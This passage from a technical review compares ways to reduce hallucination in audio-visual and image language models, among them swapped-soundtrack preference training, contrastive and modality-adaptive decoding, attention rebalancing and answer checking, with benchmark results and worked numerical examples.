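Adding noise to a soundtrack does little to break a model's association between, for example, a police car and a siren, because the noisy soundtrack still broadly matches the video. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) therefore replaces the soundtrack with one from another clip. The paper concentrates on sound because it found that video interfered with answers about sound, but not the reverse. On AVHBench, giving a model more video frames lowered its accuracy on sounds from 76.8% to 74.0%, while adding the soundtrack raised its accuracy on visible things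 from 61.5% to 77.2%.

They took 5,000 clips and had GPT-5 split each caption into what one can see and what one can hear. From these they built two kinds of preference pair:

- Attribution pairs ask what the model hears in a clip with a swapped soundtrack. The preferred answer describes the new soundtrack, and the rejected answer describes the picture.
- Sensitivity pairs keep the original caption fixed and change the soundtrack. The caption should become less probable when the sound no longer supports it.

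About 40% of the training pairs came from OmniDPO's methods. Baid and colleagues adjusted only the audio adapter in VideoLLaMA2, but in two other models they also trained a small set of added weights in the language model. The table gives rounded results for AVHBench's questions about sounds, calculated from the published scores assuming that half of the correct answers are "yes".

| Model | Perception accuracy: before | Perception accuracy: after | Resistance: before | Resistance: after |
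|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 89 | 83 | 60 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99 | 98 | 35 | 40 |
| video-SALMONN-2 | 43 | 79 | 83 | 59 |

Baid and colleagues report less audio hallucination in all three models, but they give only overall accuracy and F1 for the last two. Video-SALMONN-2 at first answered "no" to most questions, and training made it answer "yes" far more often. Its overall accuracy rose, but it also reported more sounds that weren't there, so it hallucinated more by the definition used here.

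VideoLLaMA2 also wrote better descriptions of sounds. Its score on CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches reference captions, rose from 27.9 to 43.6 with the original soundtracks and from 13.1 to 30.6 with swapped ones. Its descriptions of the picture changed less. On the original clips, CIDEr fell from 28.5 to 27.6, although a second wording measure fell by about a tenth. In one example, the trained model mentioned the crinkling of plastic but no longer identified the sandwich in the package. CIDEr does not measure how many details in a description are hallucinated.

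The sensitivity pairs can overcorrect. When Baid and colleagues used them alone, accuracy on questions about visible things dropped below that of the untrained model. Combining them with the attribution pairs avoided this.

They also tried OmniDPO in their own setup with VideoLLaMA2. On CMM, the model's resistance to reporting sounds from things that were only visible rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, but its perception accuracy in that category fell from 82.0% to 77.0%. Overall accuracy across the four CMM categories they used barely changed, from 82.5% to 82.4%. The test does not exactly repeat the work of Chen and colleagues, who adjusted all of a model's weights.

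*MoD-DPO* (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026) addresses overcorrection more directly. In training, they penalise a model if its answer changes when they corrupt an irrelevant modality, or stays the same when they corrupt the relevant one. For a question about a siren, the answer should change if the sound is distorted but not if the picture is blurred. The project page reports gains in perception accuracy and hallucination resistance.

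### Written feedback instead of a bare choice

A model trained only on choices between pairs of answers gets no explanation of what was wrong with the rejected ones. The annotators for *Align Anything* agreed more often when they also explained their judgements in writing, and Ji and colleagues based a training method on those explanations.

One method starts by training a feedback model to criticise answers and suggest improvements. The original model then answers a new question and revises its answer using the feedback. The revised answer becomes the preferred one and the first attempt the rejected one, for use in DPO or RLHF. If the feedback leads the model to remove an invented dog, for instance, the two answers may differ mainly in that detail, which gives training a more specific signal.

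| Test | Model | Before | DPO on human choices | DPO with written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (questions about images) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.03 | 88.20 | 97.36 |
| MIA-Bench (layered instructions about images) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.15 | 64.30 | 65.32 |
| Video-ChatGPT (questions about video) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.01 | 3.03 | 3.29 |
| AIR-Bench (questions about audio) | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 6.61 | 6.64 | 6.71 |
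| HPS v2 (predicted preference for generated images) | Chameleon-7B | 25.19 | 25.56 | 25.62 |

Ji and colleagues report that training with written feedback produced, on average, 5.83 times the improvement of ordinary DPO. Some of the ratios in that average are large only because the gain from ordinary DPO was close to zero. On video, for example, the gain was 0.02 with ordinary DPO and 0.28 with written feedback.

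None of the seven benchmarks they used tests for hallucination. The four that score text answers measure general quality or how well a model follows instructions, so an invented detail may lower the score but isn't counted separately. The other three score generated images or mixtures of text and images. Sun and colleagues had already shown that a model's LLaVA-Bench score can rise by seven points while its hallucination stays the same. Each kind of input also had its own model, so the results can't show whether feedback about pictures helps a model handle sound.

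### Teaching a model to abstain

Ordinary instruction training can teach a model to guess. Sun and colleagues point out that the people who write the example answers don't know what the model can perceive. If an answer names a detail too small for the encoder to capture, training rewards the model for stating something it can't see. Sun and colleagues hoped reinforcement learning would instead lead a model to express uncertainty, and told annotators to value this.

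One of their examples is a question about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle in a photograph where nobody is riding it. The model trained on instructions alone answers that the rider is a man. After RLHF, it answers that the picture does not provide enough information. The second answer doesn't invent a gender, but it still refers to a rider, when the right answer is that there isn't one.

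Training with noisy or swapped inputs doesn't teach abstention either. It makes the original answer less probable when the evidence is gone, but the model might then invent another answer instead of saying that it can't tell. To teach abstention directly, developers would need pairs in which "I can't see an image" is preferred to a confident description when the image is missing. They would also need pairs in which a correct description is preferred when the image is there, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by refusing everything.

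A related drawback is that Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoLLaMA2 lost perception accuracy, because both models more often answered that something was absent when it was present. Nguyen and colleagues faced a similar trade-off. Their network for detecting false details helped less when they protected accuracy on ordinary questions.

Even a small rise in refusals can outweigh the benefit of fewer mirages if missing inputs are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 questions arrive without their image, and training cuts the mirage rate on those from 60% to 5%. That prevents 55 mirages. If the model also starts refusing 3% of the 9,900 questions it could have answered correctly, that adds 297 unnecessary refusals. The training is then worthwhile only if a mirage is more than five times as harmful as an unnecessary refusal. That may be true when the missing image is an X-ray, but it is less likely when it is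 a holiday photograph.

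## Remedies applied while the model answers

Retraining can make a model worse in other ways, as when OmniDPO's video loss made Qwen2.5-Omni more likely to invent sounds. Other remedies leave the model's weights unchanged. Some adjust how the model picks each word, and others check the finished answer.

### Subtracting what the model expects anyway

Contrastive decoding means choosing words by comparing the model's predictions with the true input and with a degraded one. Sicong Leng, who later led the work on CMM, and colleagues applied it to pictures in 2023 as visual contrastive decoding. The model scores every possible next word twice, once with the true image and once with a degraded copy, such as one covered in noise. The final score is

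new score = (1 + α) × score with true image − α × score with degraded image

The setting α controls the strength of the correction, and at zero it has no effect.

Suppose a photograph shows a dining table without chairs, and someone asks whether there is a chair in it. With the true image, the model gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" a score of 1.5, which makes "yes" 62% likely. With the noisy copy, the model relies mostly on its language prior, and dining tables usually have chairs, so the scores are 2.5 and 1.0. At α = 1, the new scores are 1.5 for "yes" and 2.0 for "no", and the probability of "yes" falls to 38%. If a chair were in plain view, the scores with the true image might be 4.0 and 1.0. The same subtraction would produce 5.5 and 1.0 and make the correct answer more likely.

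### The objection that only the balance of answers changes

For a yes-or-no question, only the margin matters, meaning the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". If the margin is m with the true image and d with the degraded one, the model answers "yes" when

m > α·d / (1 + α)

If d were the same for every question, the formula would only raise the threshold for answering "yes". At α = 1 and d = 1.5, the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75. This helps any model that answers "yes" too readily, but the threshold could be raised without a second image. Contrastive decoding improves a model's judgement only if d is higher for likely objects, such as a chair beside a dining table, than for unlikely ones, such as a bear beside the table.

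Yin, Si and Wang made this objection in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025). They attribute the gains on POPE partly to a one-directional shift in the answers and partly to a side rule that discards any word whose probability with the true image is far below that of the top word. On a yes-or-no question, this rule often leaves only one answer, while the ordinary model in the comparison picks at random according to its probabilities. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 62%, the rule can make it right every time instead of 62% of the time, without any contribution from the degraded image.

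If that is correct, the gains should mostly disappear when the ordinary model doesn't pick words at random. Results from Qin and colleagues fit this prediction. Their ordinary LLaVA-1.5 used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations. Visual contrastive decoding barely changed its F1 on POPE (85.4% before and 85.3% after), and 51.0% of its captions contained an invented object with or without it.

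### Which input to degrade

When a model takes both sound and pictures, degrading the wrong input can make an error worse. Suppose someone asks whether an engine is audible in the clip of the silent car. The picture suggests "yes" and the soundtrack "no". The margin in favour of "yes" might be 0.5 with both inputs intact, 1.5 with the sound degraded and −1.0 with the picture degraded. At α = 1, subtracting the version with degraded sound gives a margin of −0.5, and the model correctly answers "no". Subtracting the version with the degraded picture gives 2.0, and the model assigns 88% probability to the wrong answer, because the subtraction has removed the evidence from the soundtrack.

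Chung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, let the model itself decide which input matters. MAD stands for modality-adaptive decoding. Before the model answers, they ask it whether the question needs audio, video or both, and turn its scores for those three words into weights that add up to 1. For "Can you hear seagulls?", the weights were 0.53 for audio, 0.22 for video and 0.25 for both. The model then scores each next word with four versions of the input, and MAD adds them up:

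new score = (2 + 2γb)·S(both) + (1 + γ(a − b))·S(sound) + (1 + γ(v − b))·S(picture) − γ(a + v)·S(neither)

Here a, v and b are the weights for audio, video and both, and S is the score with only the named inputs intact. The strength γ was 2.5. For the seagull question, the multipliers are about 3.3 for both inputs, 1.7 for sound alone, 0.9 for the picture alone and −1.9 for neither. In this case, MAD therefore subtracts the language prior but adds the picture-only score. A gull on screen still counts towards "yes", but only about half as much as a gull on the soundtrack.

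Accuracy on CMM rose from 73.5% to 81.3% for VideoLLaMA2 and from 72.7% to 81.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. On AVHBench, it rose by 2.0 and 4.7 points respectively. The models always chose the top-scoring word, so random sampling can't explain the gains. A cruder extension of visual contrastive decoding, which subtracts every degraded version equally, lowered accuracy on AVHBench by 7.0 and 3.2 points.

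The adaptive weights account for only part of MAD's improvement. When Chung and colleagues gave all three weights the same value, VideoLLaMA2 still scored 79.4% on CMM, keeping three quarters of the gain. Sun and colleagues, who developed PACD, repeated this comparison on four models. On CMM, equal weights scored within a point of MAD for three of the models, and higher than MAD for one of those three. Only Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did clearly better with the adaptive weights, scoring 80.3% against 71.5% with equal weights.

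For open-ended answers, the evidence is mostly a handful of examples. In one, a motorcycle stands with its engine off while someone mows grass nearby. Qwen2.5-Omni's answer describes a revving engine. With MAD, the answer is that it can't really tell what the sound is about, which removes the invented engine but still omits the mower. In another, someone shoots at metal duck targets, and VideoLLaMA2's answer describes quacking, which MAD corrects to gunfire.

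### Overruling inputs that agree

MAD combines the model's predictions from different versions of the input, so it can do little when those predictions share a mistake. On SVHalluc, it corrected only 23 of the 806 errors that OmniVinci made regardless of which inputs it had. With MAD, OmniVinci also got 111 questions wrong that it had answered correctly from the more relevant input alone.

Provenance-aware consensus decoding (PACD) treats these situations separately. If the answers from sound alone, video alone and both together differ, it takes the answer from whichever single input the model rated as more relevant, unless the scores favour MAD's answer strongly enough. If all three agree, it examines how the relevant input contributed to each possible answer in the model's last ten layers. It can then switch to another answer if the model wasn't too confident in the shared one.

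| Model | CMM: ordinary | CMM: MAD | CMM: PACD | SVHalluc: ordinary | SVHalluc: MAD | SVHalluc: PACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-AV-7B | 77.3 | 80.9 | 82.4 | 51.7 | 56.7 | 60.4 |
| OmniVinci | 82.4 | 85.4 | 87.4 | 50.9 | 53.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 78.0 | 80.4 | 84.6 | 60.2 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.4 | 80.3 | 87.3 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

On AVHBench, PACD raised accuracy by 6.5 to 8.0 points and MAD by 4.0 to 6.2.

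A much simpler method gets most of the largest gain in this table. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scores 86.5% on CMM if it gives the answer it reaches from the more relevant input alone. The model could evidently answer most of these questions, and the second input was interfering. But ignoring an input helps only on some questions and with some models. CMM's questions each concern one modality. On SVHalluc's task of judging whether speech and scene match, which needs both, the same method cut the model's accuracy from 72.5% to 49.5%, no better than guessing. It also lowered VideoLLaMA2's score on CMM.

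PACD corrected 570 of OmniVinci's 806 shared errors, but the model's total of correct answers on SVHalluc rose by only about 310, so it must have lost about 260 elsewhere. The rule for overturning a shared answer could explain these losses, because it requires only two of the ten layers to favour the alternative. PACD can therefore reject an answer that the other eight support. PACD also raised OmniVinci's score on the matching task from exactly 50.0% to 68.7%. A model that gives the same answer every time would score 50.0%, so part of the gain may come from making the model vary its answers rather than from evidence inside the layers.

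### Testing for a change of balance

Sun and colleagues checked whether changing the threshold for saying "yes" could produce the same improvements. They moved the threshold through its whole range and recorded, at each setting, how often the model said "yes" to things that were present and to things that were absent. The area under the resulting curve measures how well the scores separate present things from absent ones, whatever the threshold. MAD had a larger area than ordinary decoding for all four models on all three tests, so it does more than shift the balance between "yes" and "no" answers.

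PACD also did better than MAD, whatever threshold was applied to MAD's scores. With Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on CMM, PACD recognized 83.3% of the things that were present and wrongly reported 14.0% of the absent ones. MAD could recognize at most 77.0% without exceeding that rate of false reports. However, the researchers chose PACD's six settings using about 10% of each test's questions, so the results partly reflect tuning to those tests.

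The gains are smaller on long videos. Dong and colleagues tested MAD on their pairs of true and false claims, where a model scores only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one. MAD raised scores by between 0.8 and 3.1 points.

Their own remedy, MPRC (modality-perturbation reliability calibration), produced a larger gain. It shifts the soundtrack in time or swaps neighbouring stretches of it, then records how the model's confidence in a claim changes. If confidence in a claim about who spoke at a certain moment stays the same when the sound moves, the model probably wasn't using the timing. A small classifier, trained on labelled videos, combines these changes into a "yes" or "no". MPRC raised accuracy on pairs from 32.1% to 36.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 41.6% to 51.1% for Qwen3-Omni.

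Paired scoring doesn't fully rule out the balance objection. A model that says "yes" to almost everything can get more pairs right with a better threshold, and MPRC's classifier learns its threshold from the same benchmark. MPRC also needs labelled examples, unlike MAD and PACD, although it leaves the main model unchanged.

Neither kind of test measures how the remedies affect ordinary questions. On two general audio-visual reasoning tests of about a thousand questions each, MAD lowered accuracy in three of four results, by 0.4 to 2.5 points. PACD raised accuracy in all four, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

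### Rebalancing attention heads

Qin and colleagues found that when the model hallucinates, the picture contributes a smaller share of what mixed attention heads compute. Their remedy, HEAL, restores that share while the model writes. If the picture's current share in a head is s and the target is t, HEAL multiplies the vectors from the picture by t/s and those from the text by (1 − t)/(1 − s). For a share of 31% and a target of 50%, it multiplies the picture's vectors by about 1.6 and the text's by about 0.72.

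The table shows CHAIR scores for captions, with and without the adjustment.

| Model | Captions with an invented object: before | After | Invented share of objects: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 | 36.9 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| InternVL-7B | 46.6 | 39.2 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 29.9 | 24.6 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.2 | 23.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 25.0 | 23.1 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

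LLaVA-1.5's captions stayed about 100 words long and mentioned more of the objects that were in the photographs (79.1%, up from 75.2%), so the drop in hallucination did not come from writing less. This is some of the clearest evidence for any remedy of this kind. Models that already hallucinated less improved less.

Results on POPE were more mixed. InternVL's accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.9% and its perception accuracy from 80.0% to 86.5%, but its hallucination resistance, calculated from the published figures, fell from about 92% to 89%. By this measure the model hallucinated more, even though its overall accuracy improved and its captions contained fewer invented objects. A shift in the balance of yes and no answers can hide an increase or a decrease in hallucination.

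The target also has to suit the model and the task. Qin and colleagues used targets between 0.4 and 0.6, and found that setting the image's share too high made the output ungrammatical. They tested only images. A model that also processes sound would need a target for each modality, and the right targets would depend on the question, the same problem MAD's weights address.

### Checking the finished answer

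Rong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniConfess*, let the model write its answer first and then test what each word depends on. They remove one input at a time and recompute the probability of every word in the same fixed answer:

dependence = log p(word | all inputs) − log p(word | one input removed)

Suppose the answer mentions a dog barking, and the word "barking" has a probability of 0.6 with all inputs, 0.6 without the sound and 0.1 without the picture. Its dependence on the sound is zero and its dependence on the picture is 1.8, so the model's claim about a sound depends on the picture. The answer is kept fixed because a newly written one might differ after the first few words, and the comparison would then be between different sentences.

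Rong and colleagues found that a fifth of the tokens in the hallucinated answers they examined accounted for 82% of the total dependence, so they have the model rewrite only the suspicious stretches. When they chose the stretches by the model's confidence instead, and allowed the same amount of rewriting, the improvement was less than half as large.

For yes-or-no questions, their formula simplifies to keeping the first answer only if the relevant inputs together made that answer more likely relative to the alternative. With one relevant input, this is the limit of contrastive decoding as α becomes very large. The dining-table example again ends in "no". But suppose a chair is visible and the model is 95% sure of it, but would have been 97% sure without the picture. The picture made the right answer slightly less likely, so the formula switches to "no", whereas contrastive decoding at α =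 1 would keep "yes".

The method nevertheless did well on a collection of 3,540 difficult examples from six datasets. It raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's F1 on the CMM questions from 70.1% to 82.2%, compared with 72.8% for MAD. A language model rated the accuracy of descriptions of AVHBench videos, and the average rating rose from 6.0 to 6.4 out of 10 with the method but fell to 5.9 with MAD. The advantage shrank with a larger model, Qwen3-Omni. The method raised its CMM score from 74.6% to 80.2%, but answering several times and taking the most common answer raised it to 80.7%.

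Two features of the design favour OmniConfess. The researchers set rules for which inputs are relevant to each task, while MAD has to get this from the model. They also write instructions for each dataset, such as judging only audible things on CMM, and a good instruction can reduce errors by itself. The balance of answers also changed on CMM, where the gap in accuracy between questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no" fell from about 51 points to 14.

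OmniConfess can't supply a detail that the model never registered, because the same model rewrites the answer from the same inputs. An outside checker, such as an object detector or a claim verifier like OmniHallu's, might supply it, but passes its own mistakes on to the answer. An object detector that overlooks a small bicycle will cause a true statement about the bicycle to be removed, and it can't determine whether a visible dog is barking.

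OmniHallu's error rates can be used to estimate how many true claims are lost when a program deletes everything a checker flags. Suppose a description of a picture makes 20 claims, two of them false. If the checker catches 81% of false claims and wrongly flags 17% of true ones, the program removes 1.6 false claims and 3.1 true ones on average. The claim-level error rate falls from 10% to about 2%, but the reader loses nearly two true claims for every false one removed. At the rates measured for descriptions of sound, the program would remove 1.4 false claims and 4.8 true ones. It is therefore better to recheck flagged claims than to delete them automatically.

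A model can look again by enlarging part of the photograph or replaying a stretch of sound. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, a real close-up led to far more right answers than a generated one, so the second look has to use the original material. For a question about sound, the simplest method is to remove the picture and ask again, which is how Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reached 86.5% on CMM. The model still uses the same audio encoder, so if it mistook a siren for a car alarm the first time, it may do so again.

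### Extra computation and the models tested

| Method | Extra work per answer | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | One question about relevance, then four versions of the input for every word | Open models with 7 billion parameters |
| PACD | The same, plus an analysis of the last ten layers | Open models with 3 to 9 billion |
| MPRC | Several altered soundtracks and a text-only version for each claim | Open models, including Qwen3-Omni with 30 billion |
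| HEAL | Four versions of each attention head's calculation for every word | Open image models with 7 or 8 billion |
| OmniConfess | One rescoring for each input, then rewriting of flagged passages | Open models with 7 to 30 billion |

Measured times depend on the equipment and the length of the videos. On CMM, Rong and colleagues recorded 20.6 seconds per answer for ordinary decoding, an average of 25.4 for contrastive methods, 35.1 for OmniConfess and 38.9 for methods that generate and compare many candidate answers. On questions about still pictures, OmniConfess took 5.4 seconds against 2.2. In Sun and colleagues' measurements, PACD adds very little time to MAD, taking 1.45 seconds per question against 1.41. OmniHallu's checker is slower than most of these methods, adding about 15 seconds to the time needed to write each description.

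None of these trials applied a remedy to a closed frontier model. Contrastive decoding needs the model's scores for each word, and rebalancing its heads needs access to its internal vectors. Dong and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro without a remedy because Google does not expose the scores that their method uses. Google itself could apply such methods, and outside developers could still use a checker that works from the finished text. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 76.5% of the claim pairs right, compared with 51.1% for Qwen3-Omni after calibration, so the choice of model mattered more on that test than the remedy did.
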